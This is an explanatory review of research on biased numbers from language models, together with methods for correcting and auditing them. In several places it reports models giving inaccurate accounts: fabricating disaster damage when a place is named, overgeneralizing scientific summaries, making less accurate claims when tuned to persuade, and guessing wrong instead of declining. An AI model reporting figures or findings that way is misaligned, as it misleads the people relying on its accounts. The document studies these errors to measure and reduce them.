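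The researchers tested seven open-weight models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on 2,000 cases per setting. With only the correct source in the prompt, all seven were very accurate. With both sources, the four Qwen3 models relied more on the numbers, while Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B relied more on the text. Gemma 2 9B was the most balanced. The source that came last in the prompt generally had more influence, especially if it was the text.

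In some conditions where the text was right, the larger Qwen3 models were correct less than half the time. This shows a strong preference for numbers but not necessarily poor judgment, because the models had no way to tell which source was right. The two sources covered the same period, were equally reliable, and were each right in half of the cases.

Other settings gave the models a reason to prefer one source. When timestamps showed that one source was more recent, and the recent one was always right, the models followed it fairly consistently. They were worse at discounting a source that was visibly damaged, with half of its numbers missing or a note that the observations behind the text were incomplete or corrupted.

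The models made the most errors when the prompt included a forecast from an external tool that contradicted the observations. When the observations came first and the forecast last, Qwen3 and Gemma often had error rates close to 100%. Llama and Mistral were much less affected. Carletti and colleagues made the forecast wrong in every case, whereas a real forecasting tool would presumably be right often enough to deserve some trust.

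These preferences differ between model families, so they don't produce a bias in one direction across models. A summary that contradicts its table may mislead one model and leave another unaffected. In the tests, models only had to choose between "high" and "low", so the results don't show whether a misleading text would change a figure that a model copies or recalls.

### People who swap the numbers

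When people reverse two figures, the error can make the figures fit what they already believe. Jason Coronel, Shannon Poulsen and Matthew Sweitzer tested this in *Investigating the Generation and Spread of Numerical Misinformation* (2020). According to Ohio State University's *You create your own false information, study finds* (2019), 110 people read short descriptions of four issues and then, without warning, had to write down the numbers from memory. The numbers matched common beliefs on two of the issues and contradicted them on the other two. For example, the number of Mexican immigrants in the United States fell from 12.8 million in 2007 to 11.7 million in 2014, but most people believed it had risen.

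Participants usually got the direction right when the numbers matched the common belief, and were much more likely to reverse it when the numbers didn't. Some remembered both 12.8 and 11.7 correctly but swapped them. Eye tracking showed they had looked back and forth between the unexpected numbers, so inattention probably doesn't explain the errors.

In a second study, participants formed chains, and each passed the numbers they remembered to the next person. The first people in the chains reported an average increase of 900,000 immigrants instead of a decrease of 1.1 million, a signed error of +2.0 million. By the end of the chains, the reported increase was 4.6 million, an error of +5.7 million. The researchers measured what people in earlier tests had generally expected, but not each participant's own beliefs.

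A language model could make the same swap for a different reason. Because it writes from left to right, it often states the direction of a change before it gives the figures. After "the number rose from", the most natural continuation is a smaller figure followed by a larger one, even if the smaller figure belongs to the later year. A wrong expectation about the trend would then lead the model to give the correct numbers in reverse order. This is only a conjecture, but it would be easy to test by ending one prompt with "the number rose from" and another with "the number fell from".

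### When a place name suggests a disaster

The clearest evidence that expectations can change a model's numbers comes from satellite images. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models images of 43 disaster sites, taken before and after each disaster, and asked whether each image showed damaged or destroyed buildings. For each image, they kept the question the same and changed only a preceding sentence, which named a place but never mentioned a disaster.

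| Place named in the prompt | Damage reported in images of intact buildings | Damage reported in images of damaged buildings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The disaster site shown | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| A place with no well-known disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% |

The models also estimated the share of buildings that were damaged. In images of intact buildings, where the true share was zero, naming the disaster site raised the estimate in all 27 models, by an average of 3.0 percentage points. This comparison comes close to the test for story-fitting, because the context changes while the true share stays the same, and the result is a signed numeric error.

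Knowledge of past disasters seems to cause the effect. When the prompt also gave the date of the event, models reported damage in 21.6% of the images of intact buildings. In ten open-weight models whose knowledge of the disasters the researchers could measure, the effect was generally larger for disasters where that knowledge was greater, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The 2020 explosion in Beirut produced the largest effect.

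Using such knowledge can be reasonable when an image is unclear, because a history of disaster at the site makes damage more likely. But naming the site raised false reports of damage by 5.2 points and correct ones by only 4.2, so it made the models more likely to report damage without making them better at recognizing it. The experiment tested what models see in an image, and context might have less effect on a statistic they remember firmly.

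### Death tolls in two languages

Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, tested something closer to recalled statistics. They asked GPT-3.5 how many people were killed in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and 50 Turkish airstrikes in the Turkish–Kurdish conflict. They asked about each strike 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the targeted group.

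GPT-3.5 gave death tolls that were on average 34 ± 11% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33 ± 12% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. It also denied the strike or described another event about seven times as often in Hebrew as in Arabic. It sometimes gave such replies in Turkish, but never in Kurdish. Counting them as zero deaths would increase the average difference to more than 50%.

When the researchers looked up the Israeli strikes in Arabic news reports, they found that GPT-3.5 overstated deaths in both Arabic and Hebrew, though by less in Hebrew, the attacker's language. The Arabic news figures also matched an independent conflict dataset based largely on international reports. If a strike killed 10 people and GPT-3.5 answers 20 in Arabic and 13 in Hebrew, the signed errors are +10 and +3, so the lower figure is more accurate.

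Steinert and Kazenwadel attribute the excess to mismatched events. A model that can't recall the toll of a small strike may give the toll of a better-known one, or a total for several strikes. Strikes that kill many people receive more coverage, particularly in the language of the targeted group, so the substituted figure is usually too high. Turkish media seem to have reported few death tolls. The researchers found a toll in Turkish news for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes. In Turkish, GPT-3.5 often described an event in which Kurdish militants killed 13 Turkish citizens in a cave.

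The pattern favors each side's account of the war, but the questions contained no argument. The language may have changed which documents the model drew on rather than which side it supported. Asking in a single language with opposing framings would distinguish between these explanations. GPT-3.5 is also an old model. The researchers repeated the test with GPT-4 on ten strikes per conflict and found differences in the same direction, but the sample was too small to estimate their size reliably.

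### Summaries that claim too much

A model can strengthen a finding without changing any number. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for summaries that broadened a conclusion by extending a statement about the participants to a whole category of people, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a result into a recommendation.

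DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt, while Claude models did so in at most 20%. For medical articles, the odds that a summary contained a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high for the models as for expert writers. At that ratio, if 30% of the experts' summaries had contained one, about 68% of the models' summaries would have. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies raised the odds of such a generalization by about 90%.

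This bias runs in one direction, but it is not a numeric error. If a trial's finding that 62% of its patients improved is summarized as "the treatment helps patients," the figure is gone, so there is no signed error to calculate. The present tense may also be partly a matter of style. Peters and Chin-Yee treated the original text as the standard and did not judge whether the broader claims were justified.

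The facts a model reports may be more stable than the way it presents them. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) had a model report on data under instructions ranging from a neutral request to an order to search exhaustively for reasons to discredit or support a finding. The instructions changed the tone far more widely than the factual content. Critical instructions led to defensive, heavily hedged reports whatever the data showed, while instructions to find support changed the tone only where the data were ambiguous. When the data contained a confound (another factor that could explain the result), neither the tone nor the facts changed much.

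Larger models also resist misleading questions better. *FramingQA* (2026) keeps the evidence the same and words the question to favor either the right or a wrong answer. Accuracy under the misleading wording rose with model size within each family. In both studies, however, the evidence was in the prompt. A model that has to recall a figure can't check it against anything, so the framing could influence it more.

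### Personas and accuracy

The best evidence that models don't change figures to fit a story when they write from memory comes from an encyclopedia they wrote that way. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 write about 27,000 articles on the American civil rights movement, Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia and ancient Babylon. Each model wrote as a neutral scientific author, a left-leaning one and a conservative one. Another model broke a sample of the articles into individual claims and checked them against Wikipedia.

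The persona clearly changed the emphasis. Of 648 vocabulary comparisons, 37 showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. On Dutch colonization, the left-leaning persona used 5.6 more words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" per 1,000 tokens than the conservative one did. In *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a paper about the project's website, Saeed and Razniewski show three versions of an article about the Malay people. All three state the same facts, but the left-leaning version contains 13 words from the left-leaning list and the neutral version contains two.

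Accuracy hardly varied between personas. Saeed and Razniewski measured it as precision, the share of claims the evidence supported out of those it either supported or contradicted. Precision differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between any two personas of the same model on the same topic.

This finding makes large, widespread distortion unlikely, but some figures could still be biased. Precision is calculated over all claims, so errors in statistics may barely change it. If one claim in ten is a statistic and a persona raises the error rate among statistics from 5% to 25%, overall precision falls by only 2 points. Precision also doesn't reflect the direction of an error. If the left-leaning persona overstated a death toll and the conservative one understated it, precision would fall by the same amount for both. It also excludes claims that Wikipedia could neither support nor contradict,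 which made up 35% of the claims in Llama's articles on Dutch colonization.

Persuasion may differ from writing in a persona. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Prompts and post-training methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This fits the idea that arguing for a position distorts facts, but the accuracy measure again doesn't show the direction of the errors. The persuasive models may have misstated figures in favor of the position they were arguing, or they may have made more claims that they could not recall properly.

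### True figures chosen to fit

A set of figures can be one-sided without containing any errors. An essay on the decline of American unions can report that the membership rate fell from 20.1% in 1983 to 10.0% in 2025. An essay on their revival can report that the rate rose from 9.9% in 2024 to 10.0% in 2025. Every figure is correct, so every signed error is zero, but the two essays give different impressions. Saeed and Razniewski point out that their measure does not capture such selection or omission, and that an article with high precision can still be unbalanced.

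Selecting the figure that fits the story can also look like an error of memory. A model might give the first release of a quarter's GDP growth (2.0%, say) in a pessimistic essay and the revised figure (3.0%) in an optimistic one. The model has recalled both published figures correctly, but a researcher who compares them with the revised figure will record errors of −1 and 0 percentage points and may conclude that the pessimistic essay distorted the model's memory. The same can happen with different years, age groups or definitions of unemployment. To rule this out, researchers have to specify exactly which figure they want.

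It is plausible that models' wrong figures favor the argument being made, but this has been little tested. No study found so far has asked models for the same published statistics for opposing arguments and compared the signed errors. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) used a suitable design to study opinions. It asked ten models matched pairs of political questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones.

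The same pairs of terms could precede a question about how many migrants a particular agency reported in a particular year. Some questions should be about figures that the model reliably recalls when the prompt is neutral, and others about figures that it has to estimate, because context that shifts an estimate may not change a figure the model recalls reliably. The opposing texts should contain no numbers, because the model could anchor on them.

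## What the biases imply for training and correction

If a model answers 15% when the true union membership rate is 10%, the cause could be a bias toward typical rates, an irrelevant number in the prompt, or a tendency learned during instruction tuning. Each cause needs a different correction. Subtracting 5 points from every answer would correct this error but add error to answers that were already right or too low.

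| Cause of the error | What can reduce it | What does little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Too little information, which leads to shrinkage | A source that contains the figure, or no answer | Asking again and averaging |
| Decoding that favors the most probable digits | The mean or median of many samples | A lower temperature |
| Wrong digits in arithmetic | A calculator or program, and perhaps number-aware training | Switching off the neurons that favor the digit 1 |
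| An irrelevant number in the prompt | Asking without the number | Telling the model to think carefully |
| The order of the options | Asking in both orders and averaging | Asking repeatedly in one order |
| Effects that are exaggerated in published studies | Adding unpublished results to the training data (untested) | Checking against the same studies |
| A preference added by instruction tuning | Different tuning data (untested) | Changing the sampling settings |

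### Stretching the answers also stretches the noise

The obvious way to correct shrinkage is to move each answer away from the typical value. Suppose union membership rates in towns average 10%, and a model's pull slope is 0.4, meaning that its answers are on average 0.4 times as far from 10% as the true rates are. Its answers then average 7.6% for towns with a true rate of 4%, and 14% for towns with a true rate of 20%. Multiplying each answer's distance from 10% by 2.5 (1 / 0.4) changes these averages to the true rates of 4% and 20%.

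But the model's answers for towns with the same true rate also scatter, say with a standard deviation of 2 points, and stretching multiplies this scatter by 2.5 as well. If the model happens to answer 5.6% for a town at 4%, the corrected answer is −1%. Over all the towns, the mean squared error is

before stretching: (1 − 0.4)² × 4² + 2² = 5.76 + 4 = 9.76

after stretching: (2 / 0.4)² = 25

The RMSE rises from 3.1 points to 5.

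Stretching can help when there is less noise. With a scatter of 1 point, multiplying the distances by 2.5 would lower the RMSE from 2.6 to 2.5 points, and multiplying them by 1.8 would lower it to 2.1. The best multiplier is always the calibration slope. In the Cook County census study, this slope was usually below 1, so stretching would usually have made the answers worse.

Averaging many answers before stretching them would not solve the problem, because stretching would still enlarge the errors that a model repeats every time. Those errors made up about 90% of the squared error in the Federal Reserve researchers' GDP data for the 2010s.

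More information reduces both the pull and the noise. In the earlier example of a noisy memory of town rates, the best weight on the memory was 0.5 and the RMSE was 2.8 points. If a document about local employers halves the noise, the best weight rises to 0.8, which weakens the pull. The scatter of the answers falls from 2 points to 1.6, and the RMSE falls to 1.8. Looking up the published rate avoids the need to estimate. Without any such source, the only way to avoid both kinds of error is to leave the question unanswered.

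### Why ordinary training ignores distance

The usual measure of error in pretraining is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose the correct number is 20, and a model with one token per number gives it a probability of 60%. The loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51, whether the other 40% is on 19 or on 90, but the average of many sampled answers would be 19.6 in the first case and 48 in the second.

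Training with cross-entropy does not in itself make answers too high or too low. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) note in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* that cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real ones, so a model with enough data and capacity would learn how likely each possible answer is. But when a model falls short of this, the loss does not penalize large numeric errors more than small ones. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) defends cross-entropy as a valid way to train models to predict numbers, but does not cover models that write other text before the number.

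### Number-aware losses

In *Regress, Don’t Guess*, Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024) add a penalty for distance, which they call the Number Token Loss. It applies wherever the correct token is a number. If y is the value of the correct token, and the model gives probability pⱼ to a token with value vⱼ, the two main versions are

squared version: (y − Σ pⱼvⱼ)²

distance version: Σ pⱼ |y − vⱼ|

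By default, the training procedure adds 0.3 times this penalty to the cross-entropy. Suppose the correct first digit is 2, and the model puts 60% on it and 40% on 1. The distance version of the penalty is then 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If the 40% is on 9 instead, the penalty is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, which is seven times as large.

The squared version can miss obvious errors. If the correct digit is 4 and the model is evenly split between 0 and 8, the average is 4 and the penalty is zero, although the model would never write a 4. The distance version gives a penalty of 4.

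The researchers trained a 220-million-parameter version of Google's T5 model on more than 25 million mathematics questions. The distance version raised accuracy from 64% to 75% on the kinds of question used in training, and from 37% to 43% on harder ones. In another test, small T5 models predicted how funny people had found a joke. Their RMSE fell from 2.01 to 1.81, about the same as that of a model with a separate numerical output. Scores on a reading comprehension test did not change.

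The penalty applies to one token at a time, which limits what a model can learn from it. If the true number is 200 and each digit is a token, a leading 1 receives the same penalty whether the model would have continued to 199 or to 100. An error of 1 in the last digit also receives the same penalty as an error of 1 in the hundreds digit, a limitation that Zausinger and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that tokens for long numbers can distort the penalty because the distances between them are so large, and they recommend single-digit tokens.

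Later results are mixed. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) covers four models trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The Number Token Loss raised the accuracy of two Qwen2.5 models by about 1 percentage point each, but lowered SmolLM3's from 67.8% to 64.1% and Llama 3 8B's from 55.7% to 48.1%. SmolLM3 and Llama 3 8B have single tokens for numbers up to 999, which fits the warning about long tokens. But one Qwen model's accuracy also fell from 68.6% to 59.8% on a second set of problems, so tokenization can't be the whole explanation.

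Zuo and colleagues were testing a loss of their own, which rates the similarity of two numbers a and b as

similarity = exp(−(a − b)² / 8)

Under this formula, the similarity is 0.88 between 3 and 4 and 0.01 between 3 and 9. The new loss therefore penalizes a model less for putting probability on a number close to the correct one than on a distant one. It gave better results than cross-entropy alone for all four models on both sets of problems.

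A control experiment suggests that much of the benefit has little to do with numerical distance. The researchers shuffled the values assigned to the tokens, so that the loss used the wrong distances, and left out a second component of the loss. When a model read the time from pictures of clocks, its accuracy was 46.4% with cross-entropy, 68.0% with the shuffled values and 68.6% with the correct ones. On GSM8K, the three figures were 55.0%, 56.2% and 57.2%. Nearly all of the gain on clocks and about half of the gain on mathematics came from something other than the correct distances, perhaps the extra weight on number tokens.

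A loss that scores the whole number could distinguish 199 from 100. One such loss in Zuo and colleagues' comparison nearly tripled the time per training step for a small Qwen model, improving some results and worsening others. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, which can also reward a model for the finished number. But the main results for all these methods give accuracy and error size, not whether the errors were too high or too low, and none of the tasks involves recalling published statistics. It is therefore unknown whether number-aware training reduces bias in recalled figures.

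### Choosing which number to report

Lukasik and colleagues (2024) leave the model unchanged and use its probabilities to choose a better number. They sample several answers and combine them in the way that suits the purpose. In their example, a model rating a product review gives one star a probability of 30%, three stars 30% and five stars 40%. The most probable rating is 5, the median is 3 and the mean is 3.2.

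The mean is the best answer for squared error because, as *REAL* (2026) proves for a model that reasons before it answers,

expected squared error = (answer − mean)² + variance

Here the mean and variance are those of the possible true values, given the information available to the model. Only the first term depends on the answer, and it is zero when the answer equals the mean. Training for squared error therefore preserves shrinkage, which lowers that error.

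Other measures of error have different best answers. The table uses the earlier example of a town where the number of union members follows a log-normal distribution with a median of 500.

| What should be as small as possible | Best answer | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of not being exactly right | The mode | 306 |
| The average absolute error | The median | 500 |
| The average squared error | The mean | 639 |
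| The average absolute error as a percentage of the true value | The median after weighting each possible value by 1 / value | 306 |

Percentage error favors low answers, because a positive answer can be too low by at most 100% but too high by any amount. Suppose a town is equally likely to have 100 or 400 residents. An answer of 100 is off by 0% or 75%, for an average error of 37.5%. An answer of 250, the mean, is off by 150% or 37.5%, for an average error of about 94%. Rewarding a model for small percentage errors could therefore teach it to underestimate when it is unsure.

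Lukasik and colleagues had Google's PaLM 2 models score the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. The mean of 16 samples was somewhat more accurate than the greedy answer, with the RMSE falling from 1.08 to 1.03 for the smallest model and from 0.63 to 0.61 for the largest. The researchers found smaller gains in larger models, in some cases because those models spread their probability less widely, so their samples varied less and averaging had less effect.

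The mean is also sensitive to small errors in the probabilities. If a model puts 99% on the correct number, 20, and 1% on 2,000, the mean is 39.8, while the median is still 20. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*. They propose training the model directly on the error of its mean:

loss = (y − Σ p(v) × v)²

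The sum runs over a list of possible answers v, such as ratings from 1 to 5. When Gemma 2 9B predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews in the "Wireless" category, the RMSE was 0.78 stars after ordinary training on the task and 0.45 after training with this loss.

A model trained this way may no longer give sensible single answers. For a three-star review, an even split between one star and five has a loss of zero, yet every sampled answer would be two stars off. The experiments also mostly used short rating scales, with few enough possible answers for the researchers to list. A quantity such as a national population has too many possible values for that.

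Su and Lease (2026) compared these methods in *RELISH*, using four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and six datasets of ratings. The table gives the average RMSE as a percentage of the rating scale.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| One answer, no further training | 25.1% |
| Average of samples, no further training | 25.5% |
| One answer, after ordinary training on the task | 18.9% |
| Average of samples, after ordinary training on the task | 17.9% |
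| Training on the error of the mean | 15.7% |
| Separate numerical output (Su and Lease's method) | 12.6% |

Averaging did not reduce the error in models that had no further training. Ordinary training on the task, using people's ratings of similar texts, helped far more. This fits the case of the invented towns, where better information improved the answers in a way that rescaling them could not.

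### Asking for several estimates

When a prompt shifts the answer, it shifts every sample from that prompt. One suggested remedy is to ask for several estimates in one reply, which might lead the model to consider other values. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (November 2026), An-Sheng Jhang tested this on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-120b and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models gave either one number or five estimates with weights, which Jhang combined into a weighted average.

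The 45 tests planned in advance covered anchoring, hindsight and other biases, and some measured the biases themselves rather than the effect of asking for five estimates. Only 11 confirmed an effect in either direction. The only effect clearly larger than the minimum Jhang considered meaningful was harmful. The models read that an event had happened and then had to give its probability, which should be 100%. Asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's error on this task by 10.7 percentage points but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2.

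The anchoring results also differed between models. The anchors were the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5, and the prompt attributed them to a random number generator. With five estimates, Qwen3-8B's anchoring index fell from 0.95 to 0.34, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. These results are descriptive and don't confirm an effect, but they suggest that the method may reduce anchoring in a model that anchors strongly and increase it in one that hardly anchors.

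A follow-up experiment measured the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them in the average. Asking for weights raised the error on two kinds of probability problem by 2.8 and 2.1 points. Using the weights instead of a plain average changed the error by less than 0.1 points, so the increase came from the request.

Five estimates in one reply are also not independent, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context. A first estimate near the anchor could bias the other four toward it. Asking again in a new conversation without the anchor removes its influence. If the anchor might be real evidence, the user can compare the two answers and decide how much weight to give it.

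### Changing what models learn from

No decoding method can correct an exaggeration the model has learned as fact, such as an inflated effect size from published studies. Lee argues that adding failed experiments to the training data would correct this bias, and cites a study in which training on failed chemical reactions improved a language model's predictions of reactions. This result is evidence that failures contain useful information, but it does not show that training on them makes a model's estimates of effect sizes less exaggerated.

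Much of the missing data may not exist in usable form. Lee cites a finding that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results from a set of publicly funded experiments. A badly run experiment can also miss a real effect, so a model trained on many of them might learn to underestimate effects. Lee therefore proposes labeling failures of method separately from sound experiments that found nothing.

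Lee also outlines a second version of the clinical trial test, again without results. Models would first read about related successful trials, failed trials, or both. This would test the effect of information in the prompt, not in the training data. The planned score measures how well the estimates rank successful trials above failed ones. Adding 10 points to every estimate would not change that ranking, so the score alone can't show whether the bias shrinks.

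Post-training can add preferences that pretraining did not produce, such as avoiding round numbers when picking a number at random. Ansari also found that tuned models typically gave odd numbers between 1 and 100 about twice the probability of even ones, whereas untuned models favored odd numbers only slightly. Because the preference is in the probabilities themselves, sampling from them without adjustment reproduces it. A developer who checks for bias after pretraining but not after post-training would miss it. Nobody has shown that tuning shifts recalled statistics in a similar way, but measuring signed errors before and after each stage of training would test whether it does.

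### Rewarding models for declining to answer

Kalai and colleagues, who argue that current tests reward guessing, propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

A guess has a positive expected score only if the model's probability of being right is greater than the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure. For numbers, the scoring also needs a tolerance, such as 5% of the true value. Otherwise it would treat 19 and 90 as equally wrong when the true value is 20, just as cross-entropy does.

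Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it can't answer a factual question correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The low rates show that a leading model can decline most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong. The rates don't measure whether the remaining wrong numbers are too high or too low.

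The threshold works only if the model's confidence is accurate. When GPT-5.2 stated a confidence of 95% in Dai and Wang's tests, it was right 85% of the time. At a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9, so a model that acted on this confidence would answer and score an average of 0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5 points per question.

Even when a model's confidence is accurate, letting it decline to answer removes its least certain answers, which are not always the biased ones. This should work well against shrinkage, because shrinkage is strongest where the model has learned least. It does little about a wrong figure the model has learned firmly, such as an outdated unemployment rate.

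Declining to answer uncertain questions can increase the average bias. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is confident about 60 of them, and each of those answers is 0.3 points too high because the model learned an old edition of the statistics. The other 40 answers are uncertain estimates, half 3 points too high and half 3 points too low. The bias over all 100 answers is +0.18 points and the RMSE is 1.9. If the model declines the 40 uncertain questions, the RMSE falls to 0.3 points but the bias rises to +0.3.

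Missing answers can also bias a result even when every number the model gives is correct. A model will probably decline to answer more often for small towns, because they appear in fewer documents. If a researcher asks for the number of union members in each of 100 towns and averages only the answers the model gives, the average will overrepresent larger towns and overstate the typical number of members.

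## How to audit a model's numbers for bias

Users can find out which of these biases a model has by comparing many of its answers with figures they trust. They make most of the decisions before asking the first question: which figures to use, how to ask for them, which patterns to test and how many answers the tests need. Someone who decides these things after seeing the answers can find a pattern in almost any set of errors.

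### Fix the reference figures

The signed error depends on which published figure counts as the true one. For each question, the auditor should record the source, period, exact definition and version date, and put the same details in the prompt. "The union rate", for example, could mean the share of workers who are union members or the share whose jobs a union contract covers.

The choice of version matters much more for some statistics than for others. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) reports that American agencies revised each GDP figure in its sample 10.3 times on average, and that the largest revision changed a year's growth by 15.1 percentage points. Revisions to consumer price inflation were negligible. Definitions also change. Crane and colleagues note in their study of recalled economic data that the headline figure before 1991 was gross national product, not GDP. An auditor who checks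 a correctly remembered headline figure from 1985 against GDP will count it as an error.

### Choose questions across the whole range

The questions should cover small, medium and large true values. If they cover only industries with union rates below 10%, you can't tell whether a model overstates all rates or skews them toward a typical value. The questions should also include well-known and obscure statistics, because a model may recall the well-known ones but estimate the others.

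The auditor should select questions by their true values or at random, never by the model's answers. Someone who checks only the answers that look surprisingly high will find most of them too high, even if the model has no bias.

An audit may need to oversample rare kinds of question. For their larger study of Cook County, Shah and colleagues included all 49 census tracts with six or seven block groups. These tracts made up 16% of the sample but less than 4% of the county. Including them all provided enough data to analyze them separately, but a plain average over the sample would give them more than four times their proper weight. An audit that oversamples in this way therefore has to weight each kind of question by its real share when calculating overall bias.

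### Ask, repeat and record

To test recall, the auditor turns off search and other tools. To test a product, the auditor leaves them on and keeps the product's usual prompt and settings. The two results can be very different because a search may correct a figure the model misremembers or replace a correct figure with an outdated one.

An auditor should ask each question in a new conversation that contains no other numbers. The questions should not share a random seed (the starting value for the sampling) or a fixed set of worked examples in the prompt. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable link between a model's errors on different questions when the answers were independent draws, but did find one when all the questions in one pass shared a seed or a set of examples. Such links make the errors shift together by chance, and a statistical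 test that assumes independent errors can then falsely indicate bias.

Repeating each question a few times shows how much of the error is noise, and this is necessary even at temperature 0. When Shah and colleagues tested models at that setting, GPT-5.4 returned the same population in every run for only 13% of areas, DeepSeek V4 Pro for 22% and Grok 4.7 for none.

The auditor should save the full reply as well as the number taken from it, to distinguish extraction errors from the model's own. Crane and colleagues used a second model to extract the answers from long replies, and their program at first missed some because the second model did not always capitalize "Answer". A program that reads "14.7 million" as 14.7 would record an enormous error that the model never made.

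Where the true values vary widely in size, the auditor should also record the error as a logarithm:

log error = ln(model's number / true number)

Suppose two towns have 1,000 union members each, and the model answers 2,000 for one and 500 for the other. The log errors are +0.69 and −0.69, which average zero, but the ordinary errors are +1,000 and −500, which average +250. Both averages are correct. The log errors cancel because the model doubled one figure and halved the other, but a total based on its answers would still be too high. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so if the model can answer zero, the plan needs a rule for those answers. Shah and colleagues counted zeros and refusals as missing.

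An audit should record refusals in their own column. The auditor knows the true figures, so they can easily check whether the questions the model declined had smaller or larger true values than the ones it answered. A second round, with a prompt that demands a number, then shows the errors the model makes on the questions it had declined. The two rounds should be kept separate, because mixing them would combine errors made when the model could decline with errors made when it had to guess.

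### Match a test to each pattern

| Suspected pattern | What to calculate | Result that suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| Too high or too low overall | The mean signed error and its margin of error | The margin excludes zero |
| Typical or extreme | The pull slope and the calibration slope | A pull slope below 1 for typical, above 1 for extreme |
| Small-digit | The first digits of wrong answers and of the true figures for the same questions | More 1s and 2s in the answers |
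| Round | The share of multiples of 5 among single answers and among the true figures | A larger share in the answers |
| Anchored | The answers after a high and a low irrelevant number | An anchoring index above 0 |
| Exaggerated | The model's difference between two groups, divided by the true difference | A ratio above 1 |
| Reversed | Comparisons in the wrong order, and answers close to 100% minus the true share | More than noise would produce |
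| Story-confirming | The signed errors for the same question in two opposing texts | Each error favors its own text |

The tests for digits and round numbers need to compare the model's answers with the true figures, because those are not evenly spread either. If published rates have one decimal place and are spread evenly, about 2% of them are multiples of 5, such as 10.0% or 15.0%, so an audit of 200 rates should find about four. If 24 of the model's answers are multiples of 5, the model is rounding, unless the true list also contains 24, in which case it may be reproducing figures from its training data.

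Both slopes are hard to interpret when an audit mixes recalled figures with estimates. If a model recalls half the figures exactly and has a pull slope of 0.4 for the rest, the combined slope is about 0.7, which describes neither half. It helps to report the share of exact matches and refit both slopes without them.

Both slopes should also come from the same answers, because the pull slope alone can't show whether moving the answers away from the middle would help.

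### How many questions the audit needs

An audit can easily be too small to detect a bias that matters. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the standard formula for the number of independent observations:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / Δ)²

Here Δ is the bias the auditor wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors around their average. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a bias of size Δ if it exists.

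The GDP answers for the 2010s had an average error of 0.24 percentage points and an RMSE of 1.07, so the scatter around the average was about 1.04 points. The formula gives

n = 7.85 × (1.04 / 0.24)² ≈ 148

148 quarters is 37 years, and a decade contains only 40 quarters. With 40, an audit has about a 31% chance of detecting a bias of 0.24 points, and the bias would have to be about 0.46 points or more for that chance to reach 80%. An audit of one decade that finds no significant bias is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

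Even 148 quarters may be too few, because the formula assumes independent errors. If a model smooths a series, its answers will often be too high for several quarters in a row. If the errors of neighboring quarters have a correlation of 0.3, and the correlation fades steadily with distance, the auditor would need about 275 quarters for the same power. The auditor can avoid this problem by asking about unrelated statistics.

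Repeated answers to the same question don't count as separate observations either. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on science problems, with 64 samples per problem, and corrected two of its own margins of error that had been calculated as if the samples were independent. In the same study, pooling all the samples put one effect clearly above zero (between 0.018 and 0.102), but pairing them gave a range that included zero (between −0.053 and +0.018).

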